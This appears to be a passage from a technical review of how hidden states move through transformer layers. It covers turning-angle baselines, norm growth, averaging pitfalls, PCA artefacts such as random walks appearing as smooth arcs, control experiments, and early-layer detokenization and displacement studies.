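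The length-rotation identity explains the result if r and r′ are the lengths of two prompts' states at the same layer. These lengths are nearly equal. *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026) found that they vary by only about 3% across 40 prompts in Gemma, Llama and Mistral models. The distance between the two states is therefore close to r√(2(1 − cos θ)). *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (2026) found that the average cosine between prompts changes little across the layers, excluding the last, and is about 0.2 in the Llama and Mistral models and about 0.8 in Pythia. This makes the distance roughly proportional to r, at about 1.26r for Llama and Mistral and 0.63r for Pythia.

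Centring helps because a large shared component can hide the differences between vectors. The vectors (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a cosine of 0.98, but subtracting their mean, (10, 0), leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1), which point in opposite directions.

The same correction is risky when measuring steps between layers, because subtracting each layer's own mean removes all movement that the tokens share. In Quemy's Pythia data, that was most of the movement. A centred curve therefore measures only how the tokens move relative to one another.

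### The 90° baseline

In hundreds of dimensions, two unrelated updates normally form a turning angle of about 90°, even though that angle looks like a sharp corner in a plot. The cosine between two independent random directions is a sum of many small products, about half of them positive and half negative, which nearly cancel. In d dimensions, the cosine has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1/√d. For GPT-2 Small, with 768 dimensions, the standard deviation is 0.036, or about 2° around the right angle. For a model with 4,096 dimensions, it is 0.016, or 0.9°. A turning angle of 80° in 4,096 dimensions is therefore 11 standard deviations from a right angle, although the two angles may look close.

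This calculation assumes that updates are equally likely to point in any direction. If they occupied only 50 dimensions, the standard deviation of the angle would be about 8°. If they all shared a component, the baseline would be below 90°. A researcher can estimate the baseline for a real model by comparing one token's update with the next layer's update for a token in an unrelated text.

Hidden states in consecutive layers are related even when the updates are unrelated. Suppose the embedding and every update have length 1 and are all at right angles to one another. The state before block l then has length √l, so the tangent of the step angle is 1/√l. The step angle is 45° at the first block, 18° at the ninth and 10° at the thirty-second. It falls steeply at first and then flattens out, although displacement is the same at every layer and every turning angle is 90°. Addition alone can therefore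 produce a large rotation in the first layers and small ones in the middle, even when all blocks contribute equally, but it cannot produce a rise at the end.

Gahtan, Galil and Bronstein (2026), in *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth*, apply a baseline of this kind to a score that summarizes how similar a model's layers are. For each pair of layers, they compare how the two arrange the same 10,000 passages relative to one another. The score is 1 if all L layers have the same arrangement and L if the arrangements are unrelated. Orthogonal updates of equal size give a score of 2L/(L + 1), which is less than 2 for any number of layers, so a score close to 1 does not mean that most layers do nothing.

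Fifteen of the sixteen models scored between 21% and 44% below this baseline. Gahtan and colleagues attribute the gap largely to correlations between updates. The gap remained after allowing for the embedding and for differences in update size. A calculation that included the measured similarity between updates predicted scores even lower than the actual ones.

Weak correlations between updates can have a large effect on a path because they add up over many steps. Aubry and colleagues measure straightness with a line-shape score. They rescale every update to length 1, join the updates end to end, and divide the number of steps by the distance from start to finish. A straight path scores 1, and a path of L orthogonal updates scores √L, or 5.7 for 32 layers. Trained models averaged 4.25 and untrained ones 6.54. In a 32-layer model, an average cosine of 0.025 between pairs of updates would lower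 the score from 5.7 to 4.25. A path can therefore be much straighter than a random walk even when almost every turning angle is close to 90°.

### Averaging before or after measuring

For n tokens with updates u_1, ..., u_n at one layer, a researcher can measure each update and average the lengths, or average the updates and measure the result:

average after measuring = (‖u_1‖ + ... + ‖u_n‖) / n

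average before measuring = ‖u_1 + ... + u_n‖ / n

If each token's update has length 10 and the updates point in unrelated directions, the average of their lengths is 10 for any number of tokens, but the length of their average is about 10/√n for n tokens. That is 4.5 for 5 tokens, 2.6 for 15 and 1 for 100. Averaging over tokens before measuring length therefore makes displacement depend on the length of the text. Pandey and colleagues average first and use prompts of 5 to 15 tokens, so differences in path length between their groups of prompts may partly reflect the number of tokens.

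Averaging the states over tokens before measuring never makes displacement larger, but it can make the step angle larger or smaller. Suppose each token's state has length 10 and consists of a part of length 6 that all tokens share and a part of length 8 that is unrelated from token to token. An update of length 5 at right angles to the state turns every token's state by 26.6°. If the updates are unrelated, they cancel in a long text, and the average state does not turn. If all tokens receive the same update, the average state turns by 40°, because averaging preserves the whole update but only the length-6 shared part of the states.

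Averaging hidden states over many tokens usually shrinks the turning angles if the tokens' updates share a part that points the same way at consecutive layers. For example, if the shared part has length 3 and the unrelated part has length 4, the turning angle is 69° for each token but close to 0° for the average. Pandey and colleagues report mean turning angles of 0.27 to 0.83 radians (15° to 48°), far below the 90° baseline. Most of these angles come from averaged states, so they do not show that individual tokens follow smooth paths.

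When the first token's state is much longer than the others, it further distorts averages over the tokens in a passage. Gahtan and colleagues normally use such averages, but they repeated the analysis with each token's state rescaled to length 1 before averaging. OLMo-2-7B, where the first token's state is at most 1.5 times as long as the others, stayed 41% below the orthogonal baseline. Llama-3.1-8B, where it is up to 310 times as long, went from 24% to 41% below. Gemma-3-12b, the only model that had been above the baseline, went from 17% above to 34% below.

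## Drawing the trajectory with PCA

Distances and angles describe one step at a time. A PCA plot shows the whole path but reduces hundreds or thousands of dimensions to two. The choices a researcher makes before running PCA can reverse what the plot shows, and PCA turns even a random path into a smooth curve.

### The calculation

The usual procedure plots one token from each of N prompts, in a model with L blocks and d dimensions:

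1. Stack all the states as rows of a matrix X, with N(L + 1) rows and d columns. For 100 prompts in GPT-2 Small, X has 1,300 rows and 768 columns.
2. Compute the mean row, μ, and subtract it from every row. This is called centring.
3. Take the singular value decomposition of the centred matrix, X_c = UΣVᵀ. The columns of V, written v_1, v_2 and so on, are the principal components, which are directions of length 1 at right angles to one another. The diagonal of Σ contains the singular values σ_1, σ_2, ..., from largest to smallest.
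4. Give each state h the coordinates (h − μ) · v_1 and (h − μ) · v_2.
5. Join each prompt's points in layer order.

The first component is the direction in which the states vary most, and each later one is the direction of greatest remaining variance. The explained variance of component k is σ_k² / (σ_1² + σ_2² + ...).

Fernando and Guitchounts apply this procedure to Llama 3.1 8B, using 64 states per text, one before each attention sublayer and one before each MLP. The last state comes before the final MLP, so their plots don't include the state after it.

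Layer order matters only in the last step, because PCA treats the states as an unordered set of points. Shuffling the rows of X would not move any point in the plot. The sign of each component is arbitrary, since v_1 and −v_1 fit equally well, so two plots of the same data can be mirror images.

### Distances in the plot

Two points in the plot are never farther apart than the two states they represent. The components are at right angles to one another, so Pythagoras' theorem gives the true distance:

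‖h − h′‖² = ((h − h′) · v_1)² + ((h − h′) · v_2)² + ... + ((h − h′) · v_d)²

The plot keeps the first two terms and drops the rest, none of which can be negative. Two points that are separated in the plot therefore represent different states, but two points that coincide may represent distant states. A step in a random direction in 4,096 dimensions keeps only about 2% of its length in the plot (√(2/4096)), so a block can move the state a long way while the plotted point hardly moves.

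The plot can, however, make the angle between two updates look smaller or larger than it is. The updates (1, 0, 1) and (1, 0, −1) are at right angles, but if the plot drops the third coordinate, they appear to point the same way. The updates (1, 0, 1) and (−1, 0, 1) are also at right angles, but they appear to point in opposite directions.

The limit on distance applies to the vectors used in the calculation, so if the researcher rescaled the states first, it applies to the rescaled states. It also holds only if both axes use the same scale. Plotting software often stretches each axis to fill the frame, which exaggerates movement along the second component.

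Many hidden states project to the same point in the plane. Fernando and Guitchounts chose a grid of points in the plane, computed a full vector for each by reversing the projection, and inserted these vectors into the model. Of all the states that project to a given point, this method returns the one that lies in the plane, with average values in the other 4,094 directions. The model may never produce such a state from real text.

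### What to include in the fit

A small example shows how much the picture depends on the fit. Suppose we have two prompts, and each hidden state has two coordinates. The first coordinate is the same for both prompts and doubles at every layer, while the second is 3 for one prompt and −3 for the other.

| Layer | States | Distance between prompts | States at unit length | Distance at unit length |
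|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (10, ±3) | 6 | (0.958, ±0.287) | 0.57 |
| 1 | (20, ±3) | 6 | (0.989, ±0.148) | 0.30 |
| 2 | (40, ±3) | 6 | (0.997, ±0.075) | 0.15 |
| 3 | (80, ±3) | 6 | (0.999, ±0.037) | 0.07 |

When a single PCA is fit to the states from all layers, the first component is the shared coordinate and explains 98.8% of the variance. The plot shows two long, almost overlapping lines. The difference between the prompts, which may be what the researcher wanted to see, accounts for the remaining 1.2%. The last layer alone contributes 63% of the variance along the first component because its states have the largest norms.

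If the researcher first rescales every state to length 1, the components swap order, so the difference between the prompts comes first, with 99% of the variance, and the two paths appear to converge. The angle between the prompts does shrink, but the distance between the original states never changes. Researchers who claim that prompts converge with depth therefore need to specify which measure of distance they mean.

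Rescaling removes norm growth but not a change in direction that all prompts share. If the shared part of the states keeps a length of 10 and rotates by 90° over the network, it ends about 14 units from where it started. That is more than twice the distance between the prompts, so the first component can still follow the average path. Subtracting each layer's mean would remove this rotation from the plot, along with all other movement that the prompts share.

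Centring also affects the result. Ning and colleagues use unit-length states without centring. In the example, this makes the shared coordinate the first component again, with 97% of the total squared length measured from the origin. That percentage is not comparable with the explained variance of a centred fit.

Fitting PCA separately at each layer is useful for studying how prompts differ at that layer. *Falsehood and Impossibility Are Different Directions in an AI's Representation of Language* (2026) does this for Gemma 3 4B at layers 0, 12, 18 and 33. It also checks whether the first component at layer 12 correlates with the length of the states, and repeats the fit with the states scaled to unit length. However, the axes of separate fits are not comparable. The first component might separate topics at one layer and sentence lengths at the next, so a line from a point in one plot to a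 point in another is meaningless. In the example, separate fits show the same distance of 6 at every layer and no movement.

The same problem arises between groups of prompts. *DecodeShare* (2026) compares tasks at a given layer. It centres the states of each task, combines them, and fits one set of components, so it can measure how much each task's states vary along the same directions.

Pandey and colleagues fit PCA on layer 0 only and project all later states onto those components. This gives fixed axes but may miss most of the movement. In the example, only the second coordinate varies at layer 0, so the plot omits the growth from 10 to 80 and retains 1.2% of the pooled variance. *Intrinsic Structure* tested how well one layer's components predict the states of later layers, compared with an alternative set of directions. PCA's advantage was 0.48 one layer ahead and had essentially disappeared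 by about eight layers ahead.

Fitting PCA to layer-0 states can also fail completely. Llama adds no position vector to the embedding, so if every prompt ends in a question mark and the researcher records the last token's state, the layer-0 states are all identical and PCA has no variance to fit.

### Why random walks look like arcs

A random walk is a path in which each step has an independent random direction. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018) proved in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training* that PCA turns a long random walk in many dimensions into a set of cosine curves. They were studying plots of a network's weights during training, but the mathematics applies to any path built from successive steps, including a hidden state's path through the layers.

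The result follows from how PCA chooses its directions. Suppose a walk has n steps of length 1 in far more than n dimensions, so that the steps are almost at right angles to one another. For any direction v of length 1, let w_s be the part of step s that lies along v. The position along v after t steps is

z_t = w_1 + w_2 + ... + w_t

Because the steps are at right angles to each other, the squares of the w_s cannot add up to more than 1. Some v produces each set of values within this limit. The first component is therefore the v whose values spread the positions z_t out most.

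Values that alternate between positive and negative would waste this budget, since the position would keep returning to where it was. Values with the same sign spread the positions further. The best arrangement puts the largest values in the middle of the walk, because a middle step separates half the points from the other half, whereas the first step separates only one point from the rest. For a long walk, the solution is half a cosine wave:

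z_t ∝ cos(πt / n)

Each later component has to be uncorrelated with the earlier ones. Component k is a cosine with k half-waves, cos(kπt / n). With the same budget of squared steps, a wave with k half-waves reaches only 1/k of the height of the first, so it has 1/k² of the variance. The sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + ... equals π²/6, which gives the explained variance of component k:

ρ_k = 6 / (π²k²)

The first component therefore explains 61% of the variance and the second 15%, or 76% together. The first 12 explain about 95%. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein derived the formula differently, using matrices whose eigenvectors are waves, and checked it with a simulated walk of 1,000 steps in 10,000 dimensions. The predicted and simulated curves generally differed by less than the width of the plotted lines.

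Plotting the second component against the first gives a parabola, because cos 2a = 2cos² a − 1. The path moves steadily from one side to the other, while its height rises or falls until the middle and then returns. This can look like two processes, one that develops with depth and another that peaks in the middle layers. The forum post *the purposeful drunkard* reports that people have interpreted real layer-by-layer plots this way. It also plots random walks in 5, 25, 100 and 500 dimensions. The walk still looks random in 5 dimensions, but in the larger spaces it seems to cross the plot toward a clear destination.

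A smooth arc with high explained variance is therefore weak evidence of smooth computation. Each step of the random walk is unrelated to the one before it and turns by about 90°, yet the PCA plot shows a gentle curve and captures 76% of the variance.

However, the arc does not reproduce the three-part pattern. A cosine is flat at its ends, so the first and last steps of an equal-step random walk look the shortest in the plot. Large steps at both ends of a PCA plot need another explanation, such as large displacements or an error in recording the last state.

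### Phantom oscillations and false curvature

Wave-shaped components can appear without random steps. In *Phantom oscillations in principal component analysis* (2023), Shinn showed that PCA produces them from smooth signals, or from copies of one signal shifted in time, even if nothing in the data oscillates. Dyer and Kording (2023), in *Why the simplest explanation isn’t always the best*, compare PCA of smooth signals to a filter that keeps slow waves and discards fast ones. Many different signals have similar slow waves, so they produce similar components. Dyer and Kording illustrate the wider problem with three datasets that have identical principal components: an ordinary cloud of points, several clusters, and the outline of a dinosaur.

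*Demixed principal component analysis of neural population data* gives a short derivation for shifted signals. Suppose all coordinates follow the same curve z(t), each with its own strength a_i and a small shift τ_i. Then

y_i(t) = a_i z(t + τ_i) ≈ a_i z(t) + a_i τ_i z′(t)

Without the shifts, the data vary along a single direction. The shifts add a second direction, whose curve is the rate of change of the first direction's curve. In a language model, t would be the layer. If every coordinate of a hidden state rose in the same way, but some rose a layer earlier than others, the second component would peak in the middle of the rise. It would look like a separate process in the middle layers, but it would represent only a difference in timing.

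Dropping dimensions can also make a linear layer look nonlinear. Suppose the states have the form (x, x²) and a layer adds the second coordinate to the first. This is a linear operation on the full state. If the plot shows only the first coordinate, the layer appears to change x to x + x², which is nonlinear.

Quemy tested for this effect in Pythia-160M by constructing artificial layers that were affine in all 768 dimensions, with realistic noise, and reducing their states to 16 components. A quadratic map still fit better than an affine one on all 12 transitions, and its advantage was 88% as large as with the real layers. When Quemy replaced the real states with a Gaussian distribution that had the same mean and covariance, the quadratic map fit better on none of the 12. Most of the apparent curvature in the reduced space therefore came from the shape of the distribution of states, although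 individual states do move nonlinearly in the full space.

Reducing the states to 16 components also created rotation. Quemy built layers that could not rotate the states in the full space, and the same analysis still attributed between 1% and 23% of the predictable movement to rotation. Projecting onto two components discards far more information than projecting onto 16, so a swirl in a two-dimensional plot is even weaker evidence of rotation in the model.

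### How well the theorem fits layers

The theorem assumes many steps and far more dimensions than steps. Language models meet the second condition, with 12 steps in 768 dimensions for GPT-2 Small and 32 steps in 4,096 for Llama 3.1 8B. They have few steps, but this has little effect on the result. If the steps are equal in length and exactly at right angles, the share of variance each component explains can be calculated for any number of layers. The first two components explain 61.5% and 15.6% with 12 blocks, and 60.9% and 15.3% with 32.

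Unequal steps matter much more. When the steps are at right angles, step s of a path with M states contributes this much to the total squared distance from the mean:

‖u_s‖² · s(M − s) / M

With 13 states and equal steps, a middle step contributes 3.5 times as much variance as the first or last. PCA therefore gives more weight to the directions of the middle steps, and a two-dimensional plot shows the ends poorly. A very long step at one end can outweigh this effect. If the last of 12 steps is ten times as long as each of the others, it accounts for 77% of the total variance, and the plot shows 12 points close together and one far away. Recording the last state after the final norm can produce the same picture even if the model has no such step.

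Updates in trained models are also weakly correlated. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein analyse a random walk with momentum, in which each step retains part of the previous one. In the limit of many steps, each component's share of the variance is the same as without momentum, but in a short walk the first components get more. If all steps share a constant drift, the first component follows the drift and the others behave like those of an ordinary random walk. A first component with much more than 61% of the variance may therefore show that the updates have a common direction, but a curve in the second component is still uninformative because an ordinary random walk also produces one.

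The theorem describes a single path, but most researchers pool hidden states from many prompts. If 100 prompts followed independent random walks from the same starting point, no component could explain more than about 1% of the variance, because each walk would spread out in its own directions. High explained variance in a pooled plot therefore rules out independent walks, but not a random walk that the prompts share.

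Suppose that movement common to all prompts makes up three quarters of each step's squared length, and the rest is unrelated from prompt to prompt. The shared path then accounts for about half the pooled variance, and the first two components explain about 30% and 8% of the total. All 100 prompts follow almost the same arc in the plot because their individual movements are nearly at right angles to its plane. This agreement shows that the prompts share some movement, but it does not count as 100 separate confirmations of the arc.

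A PCA plot with low explained variance can still be useful if other evidence supports it. In *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) fitted one PCA to the training paths of many small transformers, and the first two components explained 27.5% of the variance. They projected two known solutions to the training task onto the same plane, without including them in the fit. Some paths bent towards one solution before approaching the other. They also measured the distances between the models' outputs and the two solutions without PCA, which helped confirm which solution each model approximated.

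An arc can also contain information about timing. According to a conjecture in one reply to *the purposeful drunkard*, described there as partly proved, the turning point of the second component tends to mark the midpoint of development when a process has stages. This midpoint may differ from the middle step. For hidden states, a turning point far from the middle layer would be worth investigating, but unequal step lengths can also move it.

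### Controls

The most direct control is a random walk with the observed step lengths. For each prompt, start at the real h_0 and replace every update with a random vector of the same length. This preserves the displacements but can change how fast the state grows. To preserve growth as well, the researcher can keep each update's angle to the current state and randomize the rest of its direction:

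u′ = ‖u‖ · (c · ĥ + √(1 − c²) · r)

Here ĥ is the current artificial state rescaled to length 1, c is the cosine between the real update and the real state before it, and r is a random direction at right angles to ĥ. With several prompts, the artificial updates should share as much of their movement as the real ones do. Otherwise, the control will fail to produce an arc because its updates are unrelated across prompts. The researcher then applies the same rescaling, centring and PCA to many such walks. If the real plot falls within the range of the artificial plots, its shape adds no information beyond the step lengths and shared movement.

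Comparing the plot with one from an untrained model of the same architecture tests whether training is responsible for the shape. This comparison cannot replace the random walk, because training also changes the step lengths. Aubry and colleagues found steps of roughly equal length before training and growing states afterwards, so the two plots can differ even if training has added no interesting structure to the directions.

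Shuffling the layer order is a weak control. Each state equals the previous one plus an update, so neighbouring states are usually similar in any residual network. Shuffling destroys this similarity, so almost any ordered path will look special by comparison. In a random walk with 12 equal steps, shuffling the states more than doubles the root-mean-square step. It also raises the average turning angle from 90° to about 120°, because a jump to a random point is often followed by a jump back. A researcher could report both differences as evidence of structure, although the walk's updates have none. For a pooled PCA plot, the control is weaker still, because shuffling changes only the lines between the points and leaves the explained variance the same.

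Fernando and Guitchounts used this control when looking for rotation in individual coordinates of the hidden state. They plotted each coordinate's value against its rate of change over the 64 recorded states and counted the turns around the plot. The average was 10.74 turns, compared with about zero after shuffling. But a value rises when its rate of change is positive and falls when it is negative, so any fluctuating sequence tends to circle in one direction in this plot. If the rate of change at each point is the average of the steps on either side, a random walk with 64 points and independent steps of equal expected size makes about 11 turns. The shuffled control therefore doesn't distinguish the model's rotation from that of a random walk.

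A PCA plot should include the explained variance for each layer as well as for all layers pooled. The pooled figure can be high even when the components capture little of the variance at some layers. Quemy's 16 components, for example, retain 82.7% of the pooled variance but only 12% at layer 0. It also helps to divide the length of each plotted step by its length in the full hidden-state space, because a short line between two layers doesn't show that they are close if the plot retains only 5% of that step.

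To test whether the axes depend on the chosen texts, a researcher can fit the components on half the prompts, project the other half onto them, and then repeat the analysis with another kind of text. Pandey and colleagues instead repeat their plots with UMAP and t-SNE, another nonlinear projection method, and with different random seeds. These checks can reveal whether a shape depends on one method, but they cannot rule out that it comes from the prompts or from the similarity of neighbouring layers, because all three methods are applied to the same states.

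Distances and angles are best computed in the full space, whatever the controls show. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, *Representations in Motion* (2026) plots the states at all 32 recorded layers for tasks such as lying and spatial reasoning, but computes cosine similarities and its measure of rotation from the original vectors.

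## Large changes in the first layers

The first few blocks change the hidden state's direction more than the blocks that follow, and their updates are also large relative to the state. *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* (2026), which covers Qwen, Phi, Llama, GPT-2 and Pythia models, reports that the first few and last layers contribute much more to the residual stream than the layers between them.

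The early rotation is large partly because the embedding has a small norm, so even a modest update changes its direction a lot. The first blocks also have to add information about the surrounding text, which the embedding lacks. Both reasons can apply to the same step, and the size of the angle does not show how much each contributes.

### Why a short state turns far

Because a pre-norm block normalizes its inputs, a longer state does not produce a longer update. *Directional Textual Inversion for Personalized Text-to-Image Generation* (2025) uses this property to give each block l a maximum update length, B_l. If the state entering the block has a length r greater than B_l, the step angle cannot exceed

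θ_max = arcsin(B_l / r)

An update of length at most 5 can turn a state of length 10 by at most 30°, and a state of length 100 by at most 2.9°. It can turn a state shorter than 5 by any angle, and even reverse its direction.

Token embeddings are the states most likely to be that short. *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers* (2026), whose proof requires residual stream vectors to stay away from zero, finds that only the token embeddings come close to it. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, the smallest root mean square of any state entering an MLP was 0.012 in the first block and at least 0.14 in every later one. The minimum therefore rises almost twelvefold after the first block, although it describes extreme states rather than typical ones.

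At the start of training, the embedding can already be much shorter than the sum of all updates. *Small Initialization Matters for Large Language Models* (2026) compares the two when the embeddings and weights start with a standard deviation of d^(−γ), where d is the number of dimensions. For MLPs with two weight matrices, the ratio of updates to embedding grows as d^(1−γ), so the two are of similar size at γ = 1. At γ = 0.5 and d = 4,096, the embedding's length is about 1 and the updates' is about 64, ignoring constant factors.

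### What the first blocks add

A common hypothesis is that the early layers rejoin words that the tokenizer has split, which is called detokenization. *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* (2025) gives the example of neurons that respond to "Libertarian", which the tokenizer had split into "Libert" and "arian".

In *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, Busigin and Pinter (2026) tested this hypothesis by intervening in Llama 2 7B. They took words that the tokenizer stores whole and forced it to split them, for example "poor" into "po" and "or". Near the end of the network, they compared the state of the last fragment with the state of the intact word. Some splits produced a similar state and others failed to. They then copied the output of one sublayer from a successful run into a failed one and measured how much of the gap this closed.

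For pairs with different first fragments, such as "po-or" and "err-or", copying the attention output of the second block closed 53% of the gap. For pairs with the same first fragment, such as "fo-lder" and "fo-od", copying the attention output closed only 1%, while copying the MLP output of the same block closed 53%. Attention therefore brings in information about the first fragment, and the MLP combines it with the second. Busigin and Pinter found this pattern in twelve models. Detokenization took 1 to 5 layers in models with rotary position encoding, the type Llama uses, and 5 to 10 in models with learned position vectors.

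Attention can have a large effect on the word's representation without rotating it far towards the embedding of the intact word. The three most important attention heads wrote vectors with an average cosine of only 0.053 to that embedding. The effect was specific to split words. Copying the attention output closed 6% of the gap for ordinary phrases such as "the cat" and "a cat", compared with 51% for split words on the same measure.

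In Llama 3.1 70B, the cosine similarity between the first layer's update and the hidden state is close to zero. Csordás and colleagues take this as a sign that the layer is integrating information from neighbouring tokens. However, an update that depended only on the current token could also be at right angles to the embedding, so a near-zero cosine is not enough to show that the layer adds context.

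Context may account for only a small part of an update. *On the Geometric Structure of Layer Updates in Deep Language Models* (2026) approximates each update using only the token's own state, and the result points in almost the same direction as the full update. But the approximation error correlates with the change in the model's output, with average rank correlations of 0.80 to 0.91 in four Pythia models and 0.32 in DistilGPT-2. After the first block, a token's own state already contains information from other positions, so the error doesn't isolate the effect of context.

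### Telling the two reasons apart

Rescaling the embeddings would test the geometric explanation. In Llama, multiplying every embedding by ten leaves the output of the first attention sublayer almost unchanged, because normalization removes the factor. If the original embedding and the attention output both have length 1 and are at right angles, adding the attention output turns the state by 45° with the original embedding and by 5.7° with the rescaled one, although attention adds the same information. The researcher should measure this angle before the MLP, because rescaling changes the MLP's input by making the attention output a smaller part of it.

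A researcher can measure added context by comparing the same token in different texts. In Llama, all occurrences of a token start from the same h_0, so any difference between their h_1 states comes from the context. Suppose the embedding has length 1, and the first update has a part of length 4 that is the same in every text and a part of length 2 that depends on the text, all at right angles to one another. The state turns by 77°. Without the context part it would turn by 76°, so the context hardly changes the step angle. But if the context parts of two texts are unrelated, the two h_1 states are 36° apart. Running the token alone is a poor substitute for this comparison, because the token would then come first, and the first token's state can become unusually long.

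An untrained model provides another test, since a large rotation that exists before training cannot come from a learned function. In a related analysis of OLMo 3 7B, Fernando and Guitchounts (2026, *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream*) computed each block's Jacobian, the matrix that describes how a tiny change in the incoming state alters the outgoing one. They measured how much the 64 input directions that a block amplifies most overlap with the corresponding output directions. A score of 1 means the block preserves these directions as a group, and 0.016 is the level expected by chance.

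Before training, the first block scored 0.016, while the middle and late blocks averaged 0.95 and 0.98, so the architecture and initial weights are enough to make the first block very different from later ones. Training lowered the average from 0.64 to 0.43 in the first five blocks and from 0.95 to 0.65 in the middle ones, extending the change of direction beyond the first block. These scores describe how a block transforms small changes to the state, so they support the geometric explanation only indirectly.

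The same study found that the block's contribution to the Jacobian, relative to the whole, fell with depth from 0.963 to 0.518 in Llama 3.1 8B. Norm growth could cause much of this fall, because a block responds less to a small change when the state's norm is large. The result also doesn't measure how much information a block adds from other tokens, because Fernando and Guitchounts ran each block on one token at a time.

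### Angle and distance in Llama 3.1 8B

In 2025, Fernando and Guitchounts measured how hidden states move through Llama 3.1 8B, using 1,000 passages of 100 to 500 characters from WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles. They recorded 64 states for the last token of each passage, and each step between states is the output of one sublayer rather than a whole block.

In this model, the state's direction changed most in the early layers, but displacement grew fastest in the last third of the network. Attention changed the state less than the MLP did, in both angle and distance. Fernando and Guitchounts mention similar preliminary results for Gemma 2 but do not show them.

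Fernando and Guitchounts also followed each of the 4,096 coordinates separately. Across the passages, a coordinate's values at consecutive states were correlated above 0.8 even in the earliest layers, and the correlation increased with depth. Mutual information, which also captures nonlinear relationships, dropped sharply over the first few steps, mainly across MLP updates. According to their post about the work, it then rose slowly across later MLP updates and less regularly across attention updates. They suggest that the model spreads information over more dimensions and comes to favour simpler, linear relationships.

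The early drop is hard to interpret. For normally distributed values with correlation r, mutual information is −½ ln(1 − r²), which rises from 0.51 to 0.83 as r goes from 0.8 to 0.9. A fall alongside rising correlations therefore needs another explanation, and the method offers two:

- **Repeated starting states.** Many Wikipedia passages end in a full stop and therefore share the same h_0, so 1,000 passages may provide far fewer distinct starting states, which makes the first estimates unreliable.
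- **The size of the coordinates.** The published formula adds up probability densities without multiplying by the area that each one covers. If the code does the same, the result falls as the coordinates grow, whereas true mutual information does not depend on their scale. The later rise suggests that this would not be the whole explanation.

In the PCA plot, the hidden states for different passages follow similar curved paths, with the states before attention slightly offset from those before the MLP. Variance is spread over more dimensions in early layers than in later ones. Late-layer states have larger norms, so they dominate a PCA fitted to all layers together, and the large early rotation can look small.

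### Moving the state to another point

In the same 2025 study, Fernando and Guitchounts also tested whether the model corrects a displaced state. They rebuilt hidden states from a grid of points in the PCA plane, typically 10 by 10, and inserted them before attention at layers 0, 7, 15, 23 and 31. They then compared the resulting paths with the undisturbed path of one prompt, "I'm sorry, Dave. I'm afraid I can't do that."

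The states recovered best when displaced at layers 7, 15 and 23, where the new paths varied less and stayed closer to the original. After a displacement at layer 0, the states often ended far from the average path. The results at layer 31 were even worse, but this is not a fair test of recovery because layer 31 is the last block and only one recorded step remains.

The researchers describe the effect differently elsewhere. In the paper's abstract, they place the "attractor-like dynamics" in the lower layers. In a later conference abstract, Fernando and Guitchounts report a pull towards the original states at layers 0 and 7 but not at later layers, and call the result preliminary. In their post, they also limit the effect mostly to the earlier layers. Only layer 7 shows recovery in both the paper's results and the conference abstract. Part of the disagreement may come from how recovery is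 measured. The arrows in the plots cover only the next 12 half-layer steps, or six blocks, and a state can start to move back without ever reaching the original path. The researchers report in the post that the displaced states had not returned to the normal path by the end of the network.

### Is the normal path an attractor?

An attractor usually means a set of states that nearby states approach when the same rule is applied repeatedly. A transformer applies a different block at each layer and then stops. *Depth-Wise Inference Dynamics in Transformers* (Nishikawa, Suzuki and Tagawa, 2026) therefore defines a "basin" as a set of states that lead to the same output, and does not present it as the basin of a true attractor.

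A single baseline prompt cannot show whether the displaced states return to that prompt's own path or to one that all prompts share. To find out, researchers would need to displace the states of several prompts and measure, in the full space, which path each state approaches.

The inserted states are also artificial, since they have average values in all but two directions. That average covers all layers, so an inserted state may be much longer than a real embedding at layer 0 and much shorter than a real state at layer 31. Its length is likely to be most realistic near the middle layers. That alone could favour recovery from there, because later updates barely change the direction of a state that is far too long. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) found that many kinds of intervention produce states outside a network's natural range.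 These states can be harmless, but they can also activate mechanisms that are inactive in normal use and make a hypothesis look correct. Fernando and Guitchounts acknowledge that their displacements may be unrealistic and suggest adding noise or swapping in states from other texts.

Recovery could also have a simpler cause. If only the last token's state was replaced, attention could still read the undisturbed states of earlier tokens and restore some of the missing information. Blocks also partly undo one another in normal operation. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found an average cosine of about −0.2 between the updates of adjacent layers in Llama 3.1 8B, or a turning angle of about 102°. If the two updates are equally long, the second removes about a fifth of the first. Changing the strength of one layer's update also changed the next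 layer's correction. The effect emerged during training and appeared in five of seven model families, but not in GPT-2 or Phi. Such a correction would counteract a recent change even if the hidden states had no preferred path.

Fernando and Guitchounts's 2026 follow-up did not repeat the displacement test, but its Jacobians show which small changes grow or shrink. In layers 5 to 19 of Llama 3.1 8B, only 17% to 30% of the eigenvalues had a magnitude above 1, although an appendix gives a range of 33% to 61% across layers. A change can grow even when every eigenvalue is below 1 in magnitude. The matrix with rows (0.5, 10) and (0, 0.5), for example, has two eigenvalues of 0.5 but turns (0, 1) into (10, 0.5), which is about ten times as long. Based on the product of all layers' Jacobians, small changes to the embedding affected the final state along only about seven effective dimensions out of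 4,096.

Farid measured how much each layer in Pythia models stretches its most strongly stretched direction during training. This stretching increased at every layer, even after allowing for norm growth, except for an early dip in the deepest layers of the smallest model. This is evidence against a general pull towards one path, but changes in other directions can still shrink. Whether a displaced state returns therefore depends on the direction in which it was displaced. Neither study tested whether changes within the plane of the first two principal components grow or shrink.

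## Small steps in the middle layers

After the first few blocks, each layer changes the hidden state's direction much less, and researchers often describe this part of the trajectory as smooth. They may mean that the steps are small, that they are equal in length, or that neighbouring updates point the same way. These properties are independent. For example, a path shaped like a staircase can have tiny steps of equal length but turns by 90° at every corner, while a point that moves along a straight line in ever longer jumps has aligned updates of unequal length. Comparing the trajectory to the solution of a differential equation requires both small steps and aligned updates.

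### How small the steps are

Liu and colleagues measured step angles on about two million tokens from 4,800 documents in FineWeb, a large collection of web text. In Pythia-410M, which has 24 blocks, the first and last steps turned the state by close to 90°, and the middle steps turned it much less. To represent a typical token, they built an idealized sequence of states that turns by 0.45 radians (26°) at each of the 22 middle layers. The state's length also changed a lot at both ends of the network and little in between.

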